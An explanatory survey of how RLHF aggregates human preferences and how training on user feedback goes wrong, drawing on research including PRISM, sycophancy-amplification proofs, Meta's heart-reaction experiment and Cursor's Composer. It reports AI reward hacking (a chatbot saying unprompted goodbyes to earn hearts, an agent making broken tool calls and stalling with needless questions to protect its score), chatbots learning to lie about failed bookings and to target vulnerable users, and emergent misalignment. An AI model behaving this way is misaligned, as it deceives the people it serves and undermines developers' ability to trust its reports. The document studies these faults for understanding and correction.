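This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. With a reward gap of 0, the chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 2 makes it 88%. Conversely, if a share p of raters prefers A, the gap is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

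Because each answer gets a single reward, the model treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. If 63% of judgements favour A, the model can't distinguish a population that mildly prefers A from one in which 63% love A and 37% hate it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as the preferences of a "mythical user", who may not resemble anyone in the data.

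### Pooled comparisons as an election

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's income, mood or instructions. They proved that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to judgements with different hidden contexts ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count, which here scores each answer by the average share of judgements that prefer it to another answer.

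The proof relies on the fact that, in the best-fitting model, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. An answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

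Suppose raters compare three drafts of the tenant's letter: a confident one, a cautious one, and a clumsy rewording of the cautious one. Sixty percent of the raters like the confident draft best and the clumsy one least. The other 40% like the cautious draft best and the confident one least.

| Draft | Average share preferring it to another draft (Borda) | Head-to-head majorities won |
|---|---|---|
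| Confident | 60% | 2 |
| Cautious | 70% | 1 |
| Clumsy | 20% | 0 |

A reward model fitted to all the judgements scores the cautious draft highest, even though most raters prefer the confident one. If the developer first reduces each comparison to its majority winner, the confident draft scores highest. This second method follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majorities they win. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers take a majority vote before fitting the reward model, so an apparently minor step in data preparation can change which answer wins.

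The Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that please a narrow majority and annoy everyone else. This suits a product with millions of users, though it can also favour bland answers. A more serious weakness is that the result can depend on which other answers are on the list. The cautious draft gains points by ranking above the clumsy draft, which is a poor imitation of it. Without the clumsy draft, the confident one would win 60% to 40% under either rule.

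Near-copies are common because a chatbot asked for several answers often repeats itself in different words. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that have many near-copies, but the developer then has to define "near-copy". Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60% pretended to prefer the clumsy draft to the cautious one, the confident draft would win.

Real reward models use the same parameters to score every answer, so fitting many comparisons may lead a model to rank another pair of answers the wrong way round. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can happen in a simple kind of reward model even when every rater agrees on which answer is better. The proof doesn't show how often this happens, but a developer can check by testing the finished reward model on pairs where all raters agreed.

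### What a minority can lose

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Low-income students then miss information they need to work out how to afford college.

As an invented example, suppose 80% of students are well off and each lose 1 point of satisfaction by reading about the grant, while the other 20% each gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant raises average satisfaction by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points. But the comparisons record only which answer each student prefers, not how much each gains or loses. Only 20% of them favour the answer that mentions the grant, so its reward is lower by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4.

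Asking people for scores and averaging them would solve the problem in this case, but it would give the most influence to people with the most extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because the researchers also proved that no method can always recover average satisfaction from such comparisons.

Gölz and colleagues calculated how much this missing information could reduce average satisfaction in the worst case. If each user contributes one comparison, every method can lose some satisfaction, but RLHF can lose much more than a method called Nash learning from human feedback, which does not rely on a single reward. This method trains a chatbot to do as well as possible in comparisons against the strongest competing chatbot, and the chatbot may vary between several answers when none beats all the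 others. However, these guarantees are for the least favourable population imaginable, so they give little indication of how much satisfaction an ordinary product loses.

Developers can also collect better data by asking each rater for more than one comparison. With only one per rater, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one that is bitterly split. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, two per rater are enough to tell them apart. Developers must then record which judgements came from the same person, so a company that removes rater identities for privacy should replace them with a random code for each rater.

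### PRISM and the choice of raters

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was an early large-scale attempt to record who made each judgement. In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries answered questions about their backgrounds and values, then talked to 21 language models and rated the models' answers. Many of the 8,011 conversations were about subjects such as abortion, religion and the Israel–Palestine conflict.

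The models are long out of date, but the findings about sampling are still useful. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. The researchers also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everyone. When all 100 were white Americans, the US sample did slightly better on average than when a representative 100 chose, but non-white participants did worse. No model would have pleased everyone, since even the most popular was an American participant's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with three others.

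PRISM's participants all spoke English, and the sample was disproportionately white and Western. Participants could also choose only from the answers that the models gave them, which were often alike, and recruiting more people would not fix that problem.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a bereavement. Some people would want comfort that draws on their faith, and others would want secular advice. If all the candidate answers are secular, the ratings can't show that anyone wanted a religious one. The researchers, mostly from Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and gave the same prompts to 21 models. In English, the models' answers consistently leaned towards secular values and self-expression, matching only 41% of people's preferences.

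The researchers' remedy was to ask one model to write four answers reflecting diverse values. This raised the share of sets containing at least one answer with traditional values from 15% to 60%. Models also learned people's differing preferences better from such sets than from ordinary answers by all 21 models. The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, enough to show whether people were split lopsidedly or almost evenly.

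### Does personal training help?

A developer could avoid aggregation by training a chatbot on each user's own preferences. For *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of the PRISM participants returned two years later to compare four versions of a small Llama model without knowing which was which. The researchers had trained one version on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings and another on the same ratings with an adjustment for each person. A third received a written description of the user, and the fourth had no extra training.

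After seeing one answer from each version, participants chose the personally trained one 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5%, the untrained one 22.0% and the one with the written description 17.7%. On a scale of 0 to 100, the personally trained version scored only about 1.5 points higher than the pooled one, so most of the benefit came from training on a diverse group. The version with the written description did badly largely because the description made its answers shorter, so this result is weak evidence against personalising a chatbot through its instructions.

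Simulated users were a poor substitute for the participants. Given a participant's profile and four conversations, GPT-4o picked that person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A participant's own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. AI raters may therefore reproduce the overall ranking of several models without identifying who disagrees with it.

### Reward models that keep disagreement

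Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible rewards. A wide range is a sign to the developer that something missing from the data affects people's judgements. They tested the method on a public Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs of answers for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, so the hidden context was which instruction the raters had followed.

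The researchers then scored pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of the pairs. The best version of their method, which scored each answer by the bottom of its range, did so in 13%. It was only two percentage points less accurate than the ordinary model at recognising helpful answers to ordinary questions. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher in just 4% of the pairs, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

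Another approach is to train several reward models so that the share scoring one answer above another matches the share of raters who prefer it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proves that a fairly small set can come close to this match. The number of models needed depends on the desired precision and need not grow with the number of raters. Finding the best set may still be hard, and the developer must also decide how the chatbot should use several conflicting scores.

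Keeping every preference isn't always right, either. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) agrees that a single average is inadequate, but argues that developers should first set a minimum standard that no preference can override, even though this rules out many things people want. Such a standard is sensible for cases like sexual conversations with children, which should be ruled out however many raters approve. It is less helpful for the tenant's letter, because people can reasonably disagree about how firm the letter should be.

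### From a small preference to a large change

In the last stage, RLHF makes high-reward answers more likely. A number called β sets how hard training pushes towards reward. (It is the inverse of λ in the example of the strained raters.) In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

A hypothetical chatbot can either validate a user's plan or challenge it. 90% of its users prefer the validating answer 60% of the time. The other 10%, perhaps people going through a crisis, prefer it 90% of the time. The pooled preference for validation is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between the two answers is ln(0.63/0.37), about 0.53.

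Before this training, the chatbot validates 30% of the time, so the odds of validation are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Training multiplies these odds by e^(β × 0.53). At β = 1 the new odds are 0.73, so the chatbot validates 42% of the time. At β = 4 the odds are 3.6, and it validates 78% of the time.

How the developer combines judgements also matters. Suppose five randomly chosen users judge each pair of answers and the developer keeps only the majority's choice. There is a 73% chance that at least three prefer validation, so the vote makes a moderate preference look stronger.

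| Data used for training | Recorded preference for validation | Reward gap | Validates after training, β = 1 | Validates after training, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judgements, pooled | 63% | 0.53 | 42% | 78% |
| Majority of five users | 73% | 1.01 | 54% | 96% |
| Pooled, without the 10% group | 60% | 0.41 | 39% | 68% |

In the pooled case, 37% of judgements favoured a challenge, but only 22% of answers offer one at β = 4, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Including the smaller group's judgements also affects the answers everyone else receives, raising the share of validating answers at β = 4 from 68% to 78%.

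The example assumes that rewards don't vary among validating answers or among challenging ones. It also assumes that the developer has unlimited comparisons from people who represent its users, that the reward model fits those comparisons perfectly, and that training reaches its ideal result. Real systems also combine several rewards, and one for accuracy might offset this one. Validation is not always bad either, since some plans deserve it.

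### How RLHF amplifies sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply this reasoning to answers with many different rewards. They consider messages in which a user states or implies a false belief. Each answer gets an agreement value A, which is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. They proved that training changes the rate of agreement by

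Cov(A, e^(β × reward)) / Z

The covariance, Cov, measures whether agreeing answers from the original model tend to have higher rewards than correcting ones. Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over all the original model's answers. Z is always positive, so training increases sycophancy exactly when the covariance is positive. In the pooled example at β = 1, with the challenging answer's reward set to zero, the covariance is 0.148 and Z is 1.211. Dividing the covariance by Z gives 0.12, which is the rise from 30% to 42%.

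The formula also implies that training would do little harm when the original model almost never endorses a false belief, because the covariance is then close to zero and there is little to amplify. At low β, the direction of change depends only on whether agreeing or correcting answers have the higher average reward. But at high β, a few answers with exceptionally high rewards can outweigh the rest and even reverse the direction, so a small trial run may not predict the effect of stronger training.

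Next, Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the raters' preferences. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one matter. For each such pair, they take the share p of raters who prefer the agreeing answer, then average ln(p/(1 − p)) across pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, a positive average means that agreeing answers have higher rewards. If the model fits only roughly, the average must be large enough to outweigh the error for this conclusion to hold.

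Training can make a model agree with users less even when raters usually prefer agreement to correction. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so light training would slightly reduce agreement. A developer that monitors only how often raters choose agreement could therefore misjudge the effect of training.

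Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own questions, as chatbot users do when they click thumbs-up, but they did not test this.

### What the experiments found

The researchers tested how often rewards favour agreement, using factual questions to which someone had added a wrong guess or a challenge to a correct answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and guesses that it can. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and open reward models scored all 128. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The result was similar for three reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

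The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on questions where the reward models scored agreement higher, and reduced it on the others. A model was also more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before it.

These results support the theory's main prediction, although the rewards favoured correction on most of the questions. They don't show that rewards favour flattery in 30% to 40% of real conversations, because the questions were designed to contain mistakes and commercial reward models are often much larger. The researchers also used different instructions to produce the two sets of answers, one to support the user and the other to be accurate, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging tone.

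*PRISM-X* found a similar effect with real participants. Another AI model scored the answers for several traits from 1 to 10. The versions trained on preferences scored 0.50 points higher than the others for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for behaving like a friend with shared experiences. Participants also gave higher ratings to answers with more of both traits, even after the researchers accounted for length. Training a chatbot on a user's own preferences did not avoid the problem, and may well make it flatter more if that user likes flattery.

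### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from an answer's reward when it endorses a false belief. They calculated the penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained chatbot as little as possible. If validation in the worked example meant endorsing a false belief, the penalty would be 0.53, equal to the reward gap. The chatbot would then validate 30% of the time at any β, as it did before training, so the penalty would not remove the sycophancy it already had.

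In practice, software would have to recognise both the false belief and the agreement. It could easily miss an answer that never says "you're right" but mentions only facts that support the user, and training might then favour such answers. The researchers derived the penalty mathematically but did not train a chatbot with it. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when software picked the best of several answers. It is unclear how much of RLHF's benefit such a penalty would preserve.

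Better data could reduce the need for a penalty. A developer could have people who did not write the question use a reliable source to compare answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user. This would help most with factual errors. There is often no source to consult about a risky career plan, so the guidelines would have to specify when an answer should mention the risks.

### When narrow data changes a whole model

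Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, could make it behave badly on unrelated tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment. So if a company fine-tunes a general chatbot on its own data, a poor dataset about investments could affect conversations about health or relationships.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by training a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on risky financial data. The rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the model scored lower on an honesty test.

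In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that some test questions revealed much more misalignment than others after a model was fine-tuned on a narrow task. A developer who tries only a handful of questions could therefore miss the problem. Changing the learning schedule did not clearly improve the model's behaviour elsewhere without making it learn the task less well. The model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which questions would draw misaligned answers. That might help developers choose what to test, though it would not prevent the misalignment.

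In the Llama experiment, the researchers only partly repaired the model after training. They used activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes, in this case towards honesty. The better of two versions reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to 20.8%. Both versions raised the honesty score above its level before the bad training, so a developer who checked only honesty would have wrongly concluded that the model was repaired.

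Further training on good examples might work better, because it changes the model itself. In the experiments with planted web text, later fine-tuning on ordinary conversations removed much of a learned preference for one company. But that result may not apply to misbehaviour across many subjects, which is a much broader fault than favouring one company.

Filtering out bad examples before training avoids having to repair the model later, if the developer can recognise them. Software can scan code for known security flaws, but a reckless investment tip may read like any other confident advice, and a rater without financial training could approve it. Developers should therefore have experts check a sample of any specialist dataset, test the model on unrelated subjects before and after fine-tuning, and keep the earlier version in case the new one is worse.

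## Learning from users after release

A rater can judge whether a letter to a landlord reads well and cites a real statute, but only the tenant finds out whether it got her deposit back. Users also ask things that no rater would think of, and their reactions cost the developer almost nothing to collect. But most people react within seconds, often on subjects they know little about, and some will reward an answer that harms them.

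Developers can use these reactions to look for faults, which staff then investigate, or as a reward that the model learns to maximise. Training on reactions is much riskier, because it also strengthens any behaviour that pleases users without helping them.

### What each signal misses

| Signal | Who gives it | How often | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Mostly people with a strong reaction | Only when someone bothers to click | The reason, and any harm that appears later |
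| Reactions, such as a heart | People who feel warmly towards the chatbot, often as they say goodbye | About one message in 1,000 at Meta | Whether the answer was true |
| Written comments | People willing to explain | Only when someone makes the effort | Whether other users would agree |
| Kept edits | Everyone who lets a coding agent change their code | After almost every edit | Faults the user has not noticed |
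| Repeat questions | People who still want an answer | Whenever they ask again | People who gave up, or who believed a wrong answer |
| Return visits | Every user, by coming back or staying away | Daily or weekly | Whether the product does them any good |

Users rarely give explicit feedback, and those who do are not typical. Anthropic notes that Claude users are more likely to rate conversations they find very good or very bad, so its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably over-represent both. A lack of feedback is also hard to interpret, because a message without a heart reaction may be a bad answer or a good one that nobody bothered to mark.

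Implicit feedback comes from nearly every user but is more ambiguous than explicit feedback. A programmer may keep an AI's edit because it is right or because she hasn't read it. Someone who opens a companion app every evening may enjoy it or be unable to stop.

Meta compared some of these signals before choosing one to train on. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined whether new users of the Meta AI chatbot were still active 8 to 14 days later. A rise of 10 percentage points in a user's first-day heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% higher odds for the same rise in thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. Meta treated this as evidence that hearts reflect long-term satisfaction. But people who like a chatbot are likely both to send hearts and to come back, and neither proves that they are better off.

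### Feedback forms

In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 32 asked users for feedback. The 32 included ChatGPT, Gemini, Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus and six features of eBay, which took part in the study. Twenty-four eBay staff then assessed the feedback forms of 12 products, and 13 eBay users tried a new design.

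Every list of preset complaints covered problems with quality, such as inaccuracy, so a tenant who wants to report an invented law will usually find a suitable option. Only some lists covered harm, bias or offensive content, and some products put these options in a submenu or behind a separate "Report" link, where users might not look.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons may also discourage people from reporting serious problems. When the researchers asked participants to imagine a harmful answer, some looked for another way to report it because they saw the buttons as a simple vote. A company that counts only thumbs-down complaints could therefore underestimate how often harm occurs.

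Participants found some preset options, such as "being lazy" or "overactive refusal", hard to understand, and they mostly took "unsafe" to mean physical danger. They also disagreed about whether a thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to one answer or the whole feature, so the same click can mean different things in the training data.

Most of the products gave no indication of who would see the feedback, what it was for or how much of the conversation was sent with it. Some sent the rating before the user had seen the privacy notice. Yet a thumbs rating on Claude shares the full text of the conversation with Anthropic, and a rating on ChatGPT can similarly share it with OpenAI.

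Frik and colleagues recommend visible thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with six to eight optional preset categories, a comment box, and a separate route for reporting serious problems. They advise companies to keep the categories for harm and bias even if few people choose them. This is sensible because a rare complaint about harm may deserve more attention than many complaints about tone.

The researchers looked only at free, popular products in English, and all their test users came from eBay. eBay funded the work, employs two of the four authors and edited the manuscript to protect confidential information, though the outside researchers ran the user tests. The study examined the questions on the forms, so it can't show whether better forms lead to better models.

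### Faults that models miss

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) make a strong case for listening to users in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They collected 1,000 user complaints from real chats, such as messages pointing out a mistake, and had models revise each criticised answer with and without the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fixed it 53% of the time with the complaint and 26% without it.

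In a second experiment, the researchers planted errors in good answers to difficult questions. For example, they removed the condition from a database command for deleting inactive accounts, so that it would delete every account. Feedback that explained the fix raised Gemini's success rate from about 86% to 96%.

They also tested vaguer feedback on a smaller set of answers. Saying only that the answer was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys, raised the success rate by about 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen. Explaining the fix raised it roughly three times as much, by about 9 points for Gemini and 32 for Qwen.

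The researchers then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose between the two revisions. They looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, the judge chose the one that fixed the problem in 55% of cases with planted errors and only 34% of those from real chats. It tended to favour improvements in style. A developer that replaces users' complaints with an AI judge may therefore lose some information that only users have.

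This may explain why the earlier *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) concluded that feedback in chat logs is a noisy training signal. The study compared answers using a reward model, and those rewritten without the feedback scored higher. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the scoring was at fault.

The figures for real chats are less reliable than those for planted errors. Another model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, and it agreed well with human checkers on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real chats (0.24). It also judged each revision by whether it addressed the user's complaint, which favours the revision written with access to the complaint, even if the user was mistaken.

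The experiments involved revising single answers, not training a model on feedback. Training raises a further problem because many complaints reflect one person's wishes. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is adding a requirement rather than correcting an error. A model used to screen the complaints classified only 48% as reasons to change the answer for everyone. Feedback can also reward harmful behaviour. Liu and colleagues show a real user praising a chatbot for complying with a jailbreak.

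### Tay and Chai

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn from its conversations. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Some of the posts repeated what users had told it to say, so Tay is only partly an example of bad training data. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack, but it had also let strangers heavily influence what the bot said in public.

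The developers of Chai, a companion app, deliberately trained it for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) describes a reward model that learned from signs of interest, such as whether the user kept talking. The app generated several replies and sent the one with the highest score. In live tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer and increased retention by more than 30%. The researchers measured how long people stayed, which is a poor measure of benefit when some users are lonely.

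### Meta's training on hearts

Meta has published one of the most detailed public accounts of training a chatbot on its users' feedback, based on an experiment with "Love" reactions. Users of Meta AI can press and hold a message to give it a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues built a dataset of one million messages in which they raised the share with hearts to 10%. They then trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart, given up to ten turns of conversation. All messages without a heart counted as negative examples, even if they were good answers.

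The heart model was one of three reward models:

- A helpfulness model learned from expert raters' comparisons of answers.
- A safety model learned from expert raters' judgements of harmful and harmless answers.
- The heart model learned from users.

The heart model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request. Meta tried filtering such examples out of the training data, but this helped only slightly, so it left them in and relied on the safety model to compensate.

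Meta then trained three versions of the chatbot. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and they differed only in the weight on hearts. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million messages | About 1,000 | About 1,100 | About 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
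| Unsafe answers to hostile prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The rate of hearts rose by 9.7% in the moderate version and 28% in the aggressive one. The 28% increase amounts to only about 280 more hearts per million messages. The 9.7% increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to about 19%. The interval should probably be wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one enthusiastic user can send many prompts.

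The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Meta found that the heart model's scores were poor at separating true answers from false ones, so a warm but wrong reply could score as high as a warm and accurate one.

Training also produced reward hacking, where a model earns more reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. Users often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The aggressive version began saying goodbye when nobody was leaving. When one user typed gibberish several times, it kept replying with farewells.

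Both heart-trained versions ended about half as many messages with a question. Some of the lost questions were probably filler, such as "How can I help you further?" But the tenant's letter depends on the chatbot asking where she lives, and a model that has learned to end its messages warmly may not ask.

The paper's figures don't quite support the claim in its introduction that the method increased hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". Helpfulness scores fell in both versions, and the rate of unsafe answers rose by more than a percentage point. Meta puts the drops in helpfulness at 4% and 16%, but the score has no natural unit, so a 16% lower score doesn't mean that users got 16% less help. The safety figures come from prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, so they don't measure how often unsafe answers occur in everyday use.

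Meta suggests using the heart model to screen new versions before release. Across ten earlier versions, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 (1 is perfect) with the change in hearts each version later received. But Meta had not trained those versions to earn hearts. If a version has been trained on the heart model's scores, a high score may reflect farewells as much as quality, so the screening would need an independent check.

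### Cursor's five-hour cycle

The company behind Cursor, a coding tool, has used a much faster loop to train its agent, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. Its software recorded how users responded to the current version and converted billions of tokens of interaction into rewards. The company then adjusted the model, tested it and released it if it had not become noticeably worse.

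Because the cycle takes only five hours, each round of feedback concerns the version that Cursor is about to adjust. This is a technical advantage, since older feedback could keep reinforcing a behaviour after it has stopped helping. But feedback gathered within five hours can't reflect harm that takes a week to appear.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%. Response delays fell by 10.3%, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfaction. Cursor gave no sample sizes or margins of error.

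Composer also learned to raise its reward without doing better work. It uses tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a failed task lowered its reward and a discarded one did not. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

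Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the quality of its edits, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Some clarifying questions are useful, but the reward never gave the model a reason to stop asking, and the rate of edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

Both faults came from how responses were scored rather than from what users preferred. It is also hard to set one rule for all products, because Meta's chatbot learned to ask too few questions and Cursor's learned to ask too many.

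Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulated task gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and will object, and their objections alert developers to each attempted hack.

This is a good argument for faults that users notice quickly, such as code that doesn't run. It is weaker for a security flaw that stays hidden for months. Composer at the time received its feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, and a programmer who keeps a faulty edit has in effect approved it. Cursor also credits its own monitoring, rather than users' objections, with catching the needless questions. The argument is weakest for companion apps, where users may enjoy the behaviour that harms them.

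Developers also need to monitor training on simulated tasks. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model on tasks that imitate real coding sessions. The model started leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments, or using only one of its tools. Cursor says it adds further rewards to discourage such habits when it sees them.

Cursor tried more precise corrections when training Composer 2.5. One wrong tool call among hundreds barely affects the reward for a whole task, so the company inserted a written hint where the mistake occurred and trained the model on that turn alone. Like a single reward for a long task, a thumbs-down on a long conversation doesn't show where the mistake was.

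### Experiments with vulnerable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what could happen if a chatbot trained on ratings from people who are easy to please in harmful ways. They used other language models to play the users, partly for ethical reasons. They started with a small Llama model that had already had safety training and repeatedly trained it on answers the simulated users had rated up or down.

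| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a harmful wish, such as a return to drug use | To encourage the user |
| Help with a booking | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky act | The user's good mood after doing it | To leave out the risks |
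| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

In the booking example, the simulated customers could not see the error message, so they did not have to be gullible to rate a lie higher than the truth.

A chatbot trained on user feedback can learn to harm a few vulnerable users even when everyone else rewards good behaviour. In the therapy setting, the researchers made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give those users harmful encouragement while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

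Suppose that two in 100 users reward a chatbot for encouragement and the other 98 reward it for good advice. It would get 98 good ratings by advising everyone well and two by encouraging everyone. If it can tell the groups apart, it can get all 100 by giving each group what it rewards. The majority's ratings don't discourage the harm to the other two users, because the majority never sees it.

The chatbot could identify vulnerable users from their descriptions, which mentioned traits such as being gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The researchers report that targeting also emerged when the descriptions did not mention these traits. Paid raters usually reveal much less about themselves, but a chatbot that remembers past conversations may know a great deal about the person who is about to rate it.

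The researchers then tried two safeguards. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of it. They also used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training, which helped in several cases. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to discourage people from making one, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The filter was worse at detecting this kind of harm.

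On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained chatbots often scored no worse than the original. With the safety examples, some scores improved, but the harmful behaviour remained. A developer who checked only average scores could therefore have released the chatbot with some confidence that it was safe.

Simulation can't establish how many real people would reward such behaviour, or how a commercial chatbot trained with several other rewards would respond. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, and they acknowledge that their setup for advice on risky acts is unrealistic. The Llama and Gemma 2 models they tested are now old. The experiments do show that targeting can arise from ordinary training, without a malicious developer or user, if some users give harmful ratings and the chatbot can recognise those users.

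### What Claude's users approved of

Evidence from real users is less dramatic but points in a similar direction. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, where a conversation could lead someone to believe false things, hand over moral judgements, or let the chatbot make personal decisions. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and sent the chatbot's words unchanged.

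Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about one conversation in 1,300 for distorted beliefs, one in 2,100 for moral judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe cases were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at roughly 8%. These figures count conversations with a potential for harm, and in most of them the researchers could not tell whether harm followed. The classifier's ratings were also approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels.

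Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A company that trained on these ratings without correcting for this could encourage such conversations.

This finding is a correlation, and each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to the whole conversation. People who ask for a ready-made message may be pleased because it saved them time, and nobody knows how they would have rated an answer that asked what they wanted to say. Some people may also sincerely prefer to leave certain decisions to a chatbot.

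Users gave below-average ratings where the conversation showed they had acted against their own values or judgement. Some had sent a message the chatbot had drafted and come back to say it didn't sound like them. The researchers used expressions of regret as one of the signs to identify these cases, which makes the low ratings less surprising. More worryingly, users who had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know the belief was false.

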